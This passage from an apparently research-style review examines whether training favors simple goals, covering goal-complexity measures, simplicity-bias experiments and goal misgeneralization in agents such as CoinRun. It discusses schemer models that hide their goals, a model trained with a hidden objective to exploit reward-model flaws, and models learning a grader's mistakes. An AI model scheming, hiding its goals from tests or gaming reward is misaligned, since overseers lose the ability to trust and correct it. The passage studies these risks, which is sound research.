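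Hubinger seems to have the odds in mind. A commenter asked him how much it would help to use two or four times as much optimization pressure against deception, and he replied that this "corresponds to only 1-2 bits". On that scale, overcoming 50 bits would take about 10^15 times as much pressure. Carlsmith does not assume that each extra bit halves the odds.

If the halving rule applies, rough estimates of goal complexity aren't much use, because an error of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand.

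### Splitting behavior into a planner and a goal

Measuring the complexity of a model's goal also requires a way to separate the goal from the model's capabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing behavior and preferring simple explanations are not enough to do this. They were studying how a machine could infer a person's preferences, but the argument applies equally to an AI agent.

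A planner is a procedure that takes a goal and returns behavior. Suppose we know what an agent would do in every possible situation, which is far more than its training outputs, and we want to find a planner and a goal that together produce that behavior. Any goal will work, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the goal and produces that behavior anyway. At least five planner-goal pairs fit an agent that collects coins.

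| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Search for the best way to achieve the goal | Get the coin |
| Search for the worst way to achieve the goal | Avoid the coin |
| Follow a fixed routine and ignore the goal | None |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for each action the agent actually takes, 0 for any other |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for each action the agent actually takes, 0 for any other |

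Preferring the shortest pair doesn't rule out the strange ones. Running a pair's planner on its goal produces the behavior, so the behavior's shortest description is at most slightly longer than the shortest pair:

K(behavior) ≤ K(shortest pair) + a small constant

We can also build any of the last three pairs from a description of the behavior by adding a few simple instructions:

K(strange pair) ≤ K(behavior) + a small constant

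So each of those three pairs is at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. The pair that avoids the coin is about as long as the one that seeks it, because reversing both the planner and the goal turns one into the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is very short, so their result holds only for languages that can express these basic operations briefly. They also show that the problem remains if we add running time, or its logarithm, to the length. They argue, less formally, that the pair we would accept for a human is longer than the strange ones because it has to describe exactly how human biases work. This argument seems weaker for a highly competent AI system with few biases to describe.

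The coin agent's goal has zero complexity if the planner is a fixed routine, but it has to specify everything the agent does if the planner just takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Hubinger avoids this problem by stipulating that all the candidates in the comparison have the same planner. We can define goal complexity that way, but we can't infer from it how a trained network is organized.

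Looking inside an agent can reveal which goal it has when its behavior fits opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She might want to win money, or she might be trying to seduce Bob by letting him win. In the first case, her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the second, it estimates her chance from Bob's confident behavior and calls if it is *below* 50%.

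But this works only if we know what the algorithm's variables mean. A programmer might have named one "chance of winning", but a neural network's internal values have no names.

### Whether there is a goal to measure

Some researchers doubt that an agent has a definite goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because we can describe the same goal at many levels of detail. A tennis player might want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It is unclear whether cream cheese would also give the mouse what it wanted.

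This is a serious problem for differences as small as 50 bits. Each extra condition makes the description of a goal longer, and if each condition needs its own pointer, a single one could add 50 bits. Two equally good descriptions of one agent's goal could therefore differ in length by more than the schemer's supposed advantage.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system. On that view, attributing a goal to a system with a patchwork of narrower motives could still help us predict its behavior, even if its network stores no separate goal.

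### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from prediction. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The goal-based prediction allows for mistakes, and MEG uses whichever level of competence predicts best:

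MEG = average of (log of the probability given the goal − log of the probability under random choice)

Suppose a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives its actions an average log probability of −0.50, using natural logarithms. Random choice gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG for getting cheese is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69.

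In bits, these scores are about 0.28 per decision for the less reliable mouse and 1 for the perfect one, so they can be compared with the length of the goal's description. If describing the goal takes 40 bits, using it to predict the mouse's decisions saves that many bits after 40 decisions by the perfect mouse, or about 144 by the less reliable one. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complex goals as one way to avoid explaining every behavior with a goal invented to fit it, although MEG itself has no such penalty.

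MEG combines several things we would want to measure separately. The less reliable mouse scores lower even if it wants the cheese just as much. An easier goal also lowers the score. In a small grid world with a cliff, an agent that played perfectly scored lower as the researchers enlarged the target area, because more ways of acting would have reached it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has the same MEG for cheese as one that always gets it, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair fits the same behavior.

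MEG also doesn't separate means from ends well. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one thing only through another, it scores at least as high on goal-directedness towards the means as towards the end. For example, if a schemer in training can affect the future supply of paperclips only through its reward, its MEG for reward is at least as high as its MEG for paperclips, so the score can't show that it is a schemer rather than a reward-seeker.

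Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of competence. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

In one test, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers measured how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it builds towers of 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75 because it achieves 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 fell short of 1 on some tasks, often because they took fewer measurements than they did when measuring was the whole task.

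This score reflects how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal someone has given it. It doesn't show whether the model has another goal, so a schemer that worked hard at its tasks would get full marks. If the smaller tests miss an ability that the whole task requires, a model that lacks that ability will get a lower score even if it tries hard.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises both problems and proposes combining behavioral tests with probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal values. Probes avoid relying on behavior alone, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that probes learn from examples someone has already chosen as cases of goal pursuit. A probe's results therefore depend on that choice.

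### Finding the smallest change that works

Another approach is to measure how little we need to add to a trained model to change its behavior. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task given a model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task with access to the model's weights. This is very close to goal complexity, with a task in place of a goal.

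They put upper limits on this length by looking for short programs that work. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples, and others contained an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the accuracy of Olmo3, a 32-billion-parameter model, to 72.2% on grade-school math problems. None of the three models they tested had exceeded 29.6% without help.

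This supports the idea that a model with enough knowledge needs little extra information to use it. But 4,358 bits is 87 times Carlsmith's 50, and it is only an upper limit. Instruction following is closer to what we would call a goal, and reaching the best scores on it took programs of slightly more than 10 million bits. We can't use upper limits this loose to determine which of two goals has the shorter pointer when the difference is a few bits.

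The results also depend heavily on when in training we measure. After its initial training on text, a smaller Olmo3 model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best math score. After the later stages of training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. Those stages included training data for the same math test, which may explain part of the change. If goals work the same way, months of training towards a goal would make that goal much shorter to specify, and comparing goals by their complexity at the start of training would be misleading.

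An even smaller change can be enough with reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 and trained only 13 numbers, totaling 208 bits, which controlled how strongly to apply fixed random changes to its weights. This raised the model's accuracy on the same kind of math problems from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83%.

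Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mainly changed its style, such as by making its answers longer. Their method therefore measures how easily training can bring out an existing skill, which depends on the model's earlier training data. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to do equally well, possibly because Qwen's earlier data included similar problems. Larger models also needed smaller changes, so the same improvement looks simpler in a larger model.

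Their analysis also shows how much information reward can provide. If a model makes four attempts at each problem and each attempt is right or wrong, the rewards carry at most four bits per problem. Thirteen problems could then provide up to 52 bits, enough in principle to pick out one of 2^50 concepts. Ordinary training therefore provides more than enough information to choose a pointer, as long as the candidate goals earn different rewards.

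Adapters can also change a model's general behavior, as the work on emergent misalignment shows. *An Emergent Mirage* used one of the smallest kinds, a rank-1 adapter, on a 14-billion-parameter model. A rank-1 adapter changes a whole matrix of weights using only two lists of numbers, so changing a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. However, this adapter had a scaling factor of 256, compared with 64 for a larger adapter, so a small number of parameters doesn't necessarily mean a small change to the weights. It is also hard to tell whether an adapter that produces harmful answers has changed the model's goals or only the kind of advice it gives.

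Steering vectors change a model's internal values while it runs and leave its weights alone. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), the experimenters added a vector for a personality trait at the model's 20th layer:

new values = old values + strength × vector

They then had another model rate how strongly the answers expressed the trait, and they recorded the tested model's choices in simple games, such as how much money it shared with another player. Comparing the two is useful because a model could sound more generous without giving more away. How hard we must push the model to change a choice shows how easily it can be moved in that direction, but the push might work by changing the model's tone or its beliefs about the game rather than its goal.

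Failing to find a steering vector isn't good evidence that a trait is complex or absent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when the standard method couldn't extract a vector for a trait, the researchers could recover one by transferring it from a related model with further training. They also found that some pairs of traits interfere with each other. The effort needed to add a trait therefore depends on the trait, the method, and what else is active in the model.

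### Testing on held-out cases

A goal should also predict what a model does in cases that its training left out. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and then asked teams of auditors to find it. The model learned about various flaws in reward models from documents, and further training taught it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others that the further training had left out.

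A single goal of getting high scores from reward models predicts this result, while a separate habit for each trained flaw doesn't. The single goal could also take much less information to describe. In a made-up example, 50 habits of 100 bits each would take 5,000 bits, while a pointer to "whatever reward models score highly" might take 50, because the model has already learned what that is from the documents.

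The result depends on that knowledge as well as on the goal. If a model had the same goal but hadn't read about a flaw, it might never exploit it, and would then look as if it had only learned habits. A rule such as "do the odd things those documents describe" would also predict the held-out behavior, even if the model had no interest in reward. To separate these explanations, researchers would need cases where the documents describe one behavior and reward models score another clearly higher.

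MacDermott and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which a true goal, unlike a spurious one, keeps predicting behavior when circumstances change. MEG doesn't apply this test because it scores a system only on the situations it encounters. Two almost identical agents can get very different scores if one different choice at the start leads them into different situations.

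## Experiments on which of two cues a network uses

Researchers can build small tasks in which one rule is clearly more complex than another, even though nobody can yet measure the complexity of a goal to within a few bits. They have used these tasks to find out whether training favors simpler rules, and which definition of "simpler" best predicts the result.

These experiments usually train a network on inputs with two cues that each predict the right answer. The cues agree throughout training, so the network can score well by using either. The researchers then test it on inputs where the cues disagree and see which one its answers follow. Hubinger's example of a network that sorted by color instead of shape fits this design, and moving the coin to the left tests an agent in the same way. Another version shuffles one cue among the test inputs so that it no longer predicts the right answer.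 If accuracy stays the same, the network was ignoring that cue.

When two cues are equally reliable, the one a network uses shows its inductive bias. Making the more complex cue more reliable then shows how strong that bias is.

Depending on the measure, a network is predicted to use the cue whose rule is shorter, runs faster, has lower average sensitivity, needs smaller weights or has a larger parameter volume. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several other definitions of a simple cue used in the field, such as low frequency and learnability by a network with few parameters, and expects them to agree closely outside specially constructed tasks. Many experiments therefore can't distinguish between the measures.

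### Early vision studies

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a cue's complexity as the number of cuts needed to separate two classes. Their simplest cue was a number, positive for one class and negative for the other, which takes one cut. In a more complex cue, the classes alternated in five bands along the number line, which takes four cuts. Description length and sensitivity both predict that a network will use the one-cut cue. But a network that kept its boundary as far as possible from the training examples would combine all the cues, which would also make it harder to fool.

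The networks used only the simplest cue. In one experiment, 249 complex cues and one simple cue all predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the complex cues did not change how well the network separated the classes, while shuffling the simple one reduced its accuracy to chance. Several standard vision networks also relied entirely on the digit in images that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when it trained on those pictures alone.

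Shah and colleagues then made the simple cue only 95% reliable and kept the complex cues, which now had seven bands, 100% reliable. The networks still used only the simple cue and got about 5% of new examples wrong. They got at least 98% of the training examples right, presumably by memorizing many of the exceptions. These results support description length and sensitivity equally, and they count against the idea that training finds the boundary farthest from the examples.

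*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) tested whether an untrained network can be used to predict which cues a trained one will favor. The researchers fed images to networks with random weights and trained a simple classifier to read each cue from the networks' internal values. Color was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. When two of these cues predicted the label equally well, training strengthened the networks' representation of color more than shape, and of shape more than texture, which matched the order in the untrained networks.

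They also trained a small network on strings of 32 bits. Half of each string contained an easy cue that a single layer could extract, and the other half contained a harder cue based on "exclusive or", an operation whose output changes whenever exactly one of its inputs does. The network preferred the easy cue even when it was 80% reliable and the harder one was 90% reliable. An exclusive-or rule is short to write down but sensitive to its inputs, so this result fits a complexity measure based on sensitivity better than one based on description length in an ordinary programming language.

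In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues compared four equally reliable cues in pictures of simple objects. They estimated each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest network that could learn its labels with less than 1% training error. This measure is close to the parameter count that Carlsmith favors.

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Color | 1,200 |
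| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

Based on these numbers, we would expect networks to prefer color, then size, then shape, then orientation. All three types of network that Scimeca and colleagues tested strongly preferred color. Two used it almost exclusively, and the third also picked up size, shape and orientation to a lesser extent, in that order.

Scimeca and colleagues also looked for signs that solutions based on color take up more of weight space. They disturbed the weights of networks that used a particular cue, then retrained them on data where all the cues agreed. Networks that used color kept using it even after large disturbances, while the others gradually switched to color. By this test, color had the largest region, followed by shape, size and orientation, which reverses the earlier order of shape and size. The results roughly support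 both parameter count and parameter volume, but the evidence on volume is indirect because the researchers didn't count weight settings.

### Cues that are easier to extract

The complexity of a cue's rule differs from how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied ease of extraction separately from reliability. In one experiment, they multiplied the part of the input that carried a cue by a constant. Multiplying it by 64 barely changes the rule's description length or the number of steps needed to compute it, so these two measures predict almost no effect. But the network can use the amplified cue with weights 1/64 as large, and small changes to the input are less likely to change its answer. Weight norm and sensitivity therefore predict that the network will rely more on that cue.

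As expected, amplifying a less reliable cue enough made networks favor it over one that was 90% reliable. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the amplified cue. Linear models had almost none, which makes sense because a linear model can compensate exactly for the amplification by changing one weight, leaving its best fit the same.

Hermann and colleagues also analyzed a simplified two-layer network with ReLUs, a common nonlinear unit. They found that it relies more on whichever cue has the larger value of

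amplification × separation between the classes

where separation is how far a typical example lies from the boundary. In their setup, a 90% reliable cue has a separation of 1.28 and an 85% reliable cue has a separation of 1.04. Amplifying the weaker cue by about 24% should therefore be enough to reverse the preference in the simplified network.

The same bias appeared in images. When a large circle and a small square both predicted the label, a standard vision network relied more on the circle, even when the square was more reliable. Another network classified birds that usually appeared against a matching background. Shrinking the background or removing its color made the network rely more on the bird. A cue's apparent simplicity can therefore depend on how prominent it is in the training data.

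### The two-part code

We need a common unit to predict when a network will give up a simple cue for a more reliable one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses bits. Suppose that two people both have the inputs, and one wants to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can describe a rule for predicting the labels and then send whatever information is needed to correct the rule's mistakes. This is a two-part code, and its expected length for N examples is

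total bits = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label, given the rule

The hypothesis is that a network will use the rule with the lowest total description length, which is the length of the rule plus the length needed to specify its mistakes. The rule's length is fixed, but the length needed for its mistakes grows with the number of examples. A simple but unreliable rule therefore has the lower total when there is little data, while a complex rule can have the lower total when there is more data because it makes fewer mistakes.

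In an invented example, a simple rule takes 20 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a complex rule takes 200 bits and is right 99% of the time. If a rule is right with probability q, each label costs an average of

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

That comes to 0.469 bits for the simple rule and 0.081 bits for the complex one.

| Examples | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
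| 100 | 20 + 47 = 67 bits | 200 + 8 = 208 bits |
| 464 | 20 + 218 = 238 bits | 200 + 37 = 237 bits |
| 1,000 | 20 + 469 = 489 bits | 200 + 81 = 281 bits |

The crossover comes when

N = extra bits to describe the complex rule / bits saved per label

The crossover here comes at 180 / 0.388, or about 464 examples. A longer complex rule would move it later, and a less reliable simple rule would move it earlier.

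In one of the older experiments, Hermann and Lampinen trained their network on 256 examples. Using the 90% reliable cue instead of the 80% reliable one saves about 0.25 bits per label, or 65 bits in total, so the two-part code predicts their result only if the exclusive-or rule takes at least 65 more bits to describe than the other cue's rule. In an ordinary programming language, the difference would probably be much smaller.

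Shah and colleagues' 95% reliable cue gave no information about one example in ten, so a rule based on it needs an average of 0.1 extra bits per label. If the seven-band rule took 60 more bits to describe, or ten for each of its six cuts, the total for rule and labels would be lower with the seven-band rule after 600 examples. The networks didn't switch to it, even though they had enough data to learn the seven-band cues perfectly when the simple cue was missing. Either these rules are much longer in whatever encoding a network uses, or training doesn't find the rule with the lowest total.

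### Testing the crossover

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* avoids choosing a programming language by measuring a rule's length with the network itself. The experimenters shuffled every cue except one and trained fresh networks on larger and larger sets of examples. At each size, they measured how many bits the network needed per label on new examples, then added up the bits beyond its final level. If a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples and 0.1 bits after that, the rule's length is 100 × 0.9, or 90 bits. The same kind of area under a learning curve gives a rough estimate of epiplexity.

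A rule is therefore short if the network learns it from few examples. The experiment tests only whether the speed at which networks learn each cue separately can predict which one they will use when both are available. A successful prediction isn't trivial, since the measurements come from separate training runs, but it doesn't show that networks prefer rules with short Python programs.

In the test, the network had to classify images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was 5 or higher. Each image could contain three cues.

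- The digit's shape determined the label, although the experimenters could flip some labels to make this cue less reliable.
- The digit was red or green. In one group of images, red meant a high digit, and in the other group it meant a low one.
- A column of 32 pixels at the edge of the image formed a "watermark", which showed which group the image belonged to. Each group had its own set of random patterns, so a network had to memorize them to use this cue.

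The first scenario had no watermark, and three-quarters of the images came from one group. Color alone was therefore 75% reliable, while shape was perfectly reliable but harder to learn. The two-part code predicts that networks will use color when trained on few examples and shape when trained on many.

In the second scenario the groups were the same size, so color was useless without the watermark. The experimenters also flipped 15% of the labels, which made shape 85% reliable. A network that memorized all 100 watermark patterns could identify each example's group and then use color to predict every label, including the flipped ones. The two-part code predicts that networks will rely on shape with a moderate amount of data and switch to the watermark and color with more data.

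We can roughly estimate the delay by imagining a program that lists the patterns. One hundred 32-bit patterns take 3,200 bits, and using them instead of shape saves 0.61 bits per label, so the savings match the length of the list after about 5,200 examples. With 20 patterns, this would take about 1,050 examples.

Both predictions were correct. The experimenters then varied the reliability of the cues and the number of watermark patterns, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points. Networks abandoned the color cue sooner when it was less reliable, and took longer to adopt the watermark when there were more patterns to memorize. The switches were more gradual than the theory predicts, because networks near the switching point used both cues, while the theory compares only rules that each use one cue.

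This is good evidence that the two-part code describes small networks, if we measure a rule's length by how quickly the networks learn it. All the networks had only two hidden layers, because estimating a rule's length requires training many networks from scratch. The experiment didn't compare this measure with sensitivity or weight norm, either of which could explain why some cues take longer to learn.

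The second scenario is also a warning about training with flawed grading. If a grader's mistakes depend on something the model can recognize, enough data will make it worthwhile for the model to learn when they happen. The model's behavior would then match the grader's mistakes instead of what the developers intended. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* points out that limiting the data can sometimes prevent this, but with too little data the network learns the simplest shortcut.

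### Hierarchy or word order

Studies of language have tested the two-part code with grammars instead of learning curves. To turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. A network could learn to move the main clause's helping verb or the first helping verb in the sentence. Both rules work here, but they give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". Moving the first helping verb produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

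The word-order rule looks shorter and quicker to apply, so measuring complexity by either description length or computation time seems to predict that networks will learn it. In early experiments, they usually did. Then, in 2023, Murty and colleagues found that transformers could learn the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had fitted every example.

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues traced the disagreement to what the networks had to predict. The earlier experiments trained networks to produce only the answer, while Murty and colleagues trained them to predict every word, including those of the original sentence. Ahuja and colleagues compared five ways of training on five tasks, and only training to predict every word led consistently to the hierarchical rule. Even with that training, transformers averaged only about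 76% accuracy on the first word of new kinds of question, although some runs reached 100%.

They suggested that the hierarchical rule is simpler once a network has to model whole sentences. They tested this with a task in which a verb has to agree with a noun. In "my zebra by the yaks swims", the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with "zebra", while the word-order rule makes it agree with "yaks", the nearest noun. Both rules depend on a single noun, so average sensitivity gives little reason to prefer either.

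Ahuja and colleagues wrote a grammar for each rule and measured the description length of the grammar and of the data encoded with it. They also included a grammar that lists the sentence types and one that lets words appear in any order. The table shows the description length of each grammar plus that of the data, in units of log probability.

| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
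|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 367 + 639 = 1,006 | 169 + 34 = 203 |
| Word order | 619 + 616 = 1,235 | 190 + 30 = 220 |
| List of sentence types | 4,567 + 574 = 5,141 | 281 + 30 = 311 |
| Any order | 58 + 2,297 = 2,355 | 51 + 121 = 172 |

With 120 types, the word-order grammar fits the data slightly better but takes much longer to describe, because it repeats similar rules for different positions in a sentence. The hierarchical grammar therefore has the lowest total. With 12 types, the grammar that allows any order has a lower total than either of the two main grammars.

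Consistent with this, transformers trained on 120 types chose the verb form that the hierarchical rule requires almost 100% of the time. Those trained on 12 types chose it about half the time, which shows no preference for either rule. Both training sets contained 50,000 sentences, so the difference came from the sentences' variety rather than their number.

This supports using the two-part code rather than comparing how simple two rules look in isolation. But the result depends on counting each sentence type only once. In the larger experiment, the networks saw about 400 sentences of each type. If we multiply the code lengths for the data by 400, the list of sentence types has the shortest total, and a list can't predict what a network will do with new types. Ahuja and colleagues claim only that the grammars correlate with the networks' behavior, not that the networks contain them.

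They also found that a network can contain both rules. In the question task, one partly trained network followed the hierarchical rule on only 30% of test sentences. Switching off some of its attention heads, the parts that move information between words, left a smaller network that followed the hierarchical rule every time. Switching off a different set left one that always followed the word-order rule. They could still find both smaller networks late in training, when the full network mostly followed the hierarchical rule. After they added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a smaller network that followed the word-order rule.

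### Parity cues

Paren's study uses cues on which description length and sensitivity disagree. Each cue is a string of bits, and the label is the parity of a hidden half of them. The rule has a short description because it only needs to specify which bits matter, which takes about 6 bits for an 8-bit cue and 10 bits for a 12-bit cue. But its average sensitivity is high, at 4 for the 8-bit cue and 6 for the 12-bit cue.

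One experiment combined an 8-bit cue that was 85% reliable with another cue of 6 to 12 bits, whose reliability varied. If the other cue has 12 bits and is perfectly reliable, its rule takes about 4 more bits to describe but saves 0.61 bits per label, so a two-part code in an ordinary programming language would switch to it after seven examples. Paren compared transformers with simple layered networks, and both used the better cue in every case with at least 80,000 examples, but not always with fewer. More data moved networks towards the better cue, as the two-part code predicts, but the length of a parity rule in an ordinary language is a very poor guide to how much data they need.

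More data didn't always help, either. Paren combined five short cues that were each 60% reliable with one perfect cue of up to 14 bits. With 8,000 examples, both the simple networks and the transformers fitted almost all the training data but usually failed to use the perfect cue if it had 10 bits or more. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the simple networks improved, but the transformers often did worse.

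The problem seems to be that transformers learn these rules slowly. When Paren trained them on a single 18-bit cue for 10,000 steps, they got 76% of new examples right after training on 8,000 examples but only 50% after training on 80,000. In the larger run, they hadn't learned the training examples either. With ten times as many steps, they got everything right. The two-part code compares finished rules, so it can't predict which rule a network will use if training stops before the network has learned the better one.

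Transformers did better than the simple networks with unreliable labels but worse with long parities. Both results fit the preference for low sensitivity that Bhattamishra and colleagues found. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because Paren's transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with different settings.

### From cues to goals

These experiments are most relevant to proxy goals. In the coin game, an agent that goes right responds to a different cue than an agent that goes for the coin. The experiments suggest that training can favor the easier cue even if it is somewhat less reliable. Moving the coin in some training levels would make "go right" less reliable and so bring the crossover closer.

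We learn much less about schemers from these experiments. A schemer has to recognize what its developers want as accurately as the aligned model does, so both models may extract the same cues. The models differ in why they act on those cues. If they also score equally well, neither saves any bits per label over the other, so no amount of data produces a crossover.

The networks in these experiments also had to learn to recognize each cue from scratch, which may be most of what makes a cue hard to adopt. A language model already knows many concepts before it is trained to pursue a goal, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* suggests that such earlier training makes complex cues easier to adopt. The remaining difference in difficulty between two goals could then be only the difference between two pointers to concepts the model already knows, which these experiments don't measure.

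Experimenters also know which cues to look for, because they usually put them there. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that researchers rely on partly artificial images because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. When Scimeca and colleagues used photographs of faces, the networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, but these three cues together couldn't explain the networks' perfect accuracy, so the networks were probably using something else that nobody had labeled. An agent's goal could be just as hard to guess, and unlike a digit classifier, an agent that recognizes a test may hide its goal.

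## Experiments on which goal a trained agent adopts

An agent that learned the wrong goal can be hard to distinguish from one that is bad at its task. Researchers who study goals therefore look for "goal misgeneralization", in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

### The coin, the corner and the yellow line

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the CoinRun experiment. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

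The researchers then trained other agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels made agents far more likely to go for the coin, and moving it in more levels strengthened the effect. With the coin moved in 2% of levels, an agent that always went right would lose at most 2% of its reward, so a small difference in reward was enough to overcome the bias towards going right. The agents could in principle have learned to go right with some strange exceptions for the moved coins. They learned to get the coin instead, which fits the idea that training favours simple solutions, but many measures of simplicity would lead to the same prediction.

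*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level, which was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

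In another maze, the agent had to reach a randomly placed yellow line. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that color is a simpler cue than shape.

The last game rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. "Collect keys" isn't obviously a shorter goal than "open chests". Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned it because chances to pick up a key are more frequent than rewards. If so, a proxy goal can be easier to learn without being simpler.

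### Which measure favors "go right"

A CoinRun agent that seeks the coin and one that just goes right both have to see obstacles and time their jumps, but the one that goes right needs no concept of a coin. It is therefore simpler by description length, and it is also simpler by average sensitivity.

The comparison of lengths assumes that the network receives only the ordinary picture. If the game also drew an arrow pointing from the agent to the coin, "follow the arrow" would be about as short as "go right". "Get the coin" would also be short for a network that could already recognize coins.

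Even within one agent, the easiest proxy can depend on what a part of the network has to compute. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level, it kept moving right, past the wall, all 114 times it got there. But the critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and its estimates did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The actor had apparently learned "go right", while the critic had learned something like "be at the wall".

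This makes sense given what each part does. Moving right works from anywhere in a training level, so the actor doesn't need a landmark. The critic has to estimate how close the agent is to the reward, and a rule for moving right doesn't help with that.

### Color, shape and the random seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why the maze agent preferred the yellow gem. That agent had seen a shrunken picture of the maze, in which lines disappeared about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time, so the researchers built a simpler maze where both objects were always visible and had pure colors.

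Most of the first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. The 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and their training levels.

The explanation is that the network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. Against a black background, an agent that uses only the green channel can't distinguish a green line from a yellow one, and it can't detect a red line at all. It will therefore choose the yellow gem over the red line, which looks like a preference for color over shape.

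To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents with black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels. An agent's choice between these lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so something else also mattered. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned the shape.

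A ranking that puts color before shape compares the wrong candidates, because the agents were mostly choosing between following the red channel and following the green one. Those two rules have about the same description length, running time, sensitivity and weight norm, so none of these measures gives a strong reason to expect one rather than the other. A simplicity argument can still predict odds, since two equally simple rules should each turn up about half the time, but it can't predict which one a particular agent will follow.

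Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If each extra bit of complexity halves a goal's probability, a probability of 1 in 512 corresponds to nine extra bits. But one agent is too few to estimate the probability, and its preference might have come from a chance event early in training rather than a more complex rule.

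### What earlier training leaves behind

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in a different maze to reach an object such as a red cross. The agents' later choices depended more on shape than on color, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. Brown and Young attribute this to the type of network, but Langosco and colleagues' agents also learned from images. Together, the two results suggest that color isn't consistently simpler than shape, even for maze agents.

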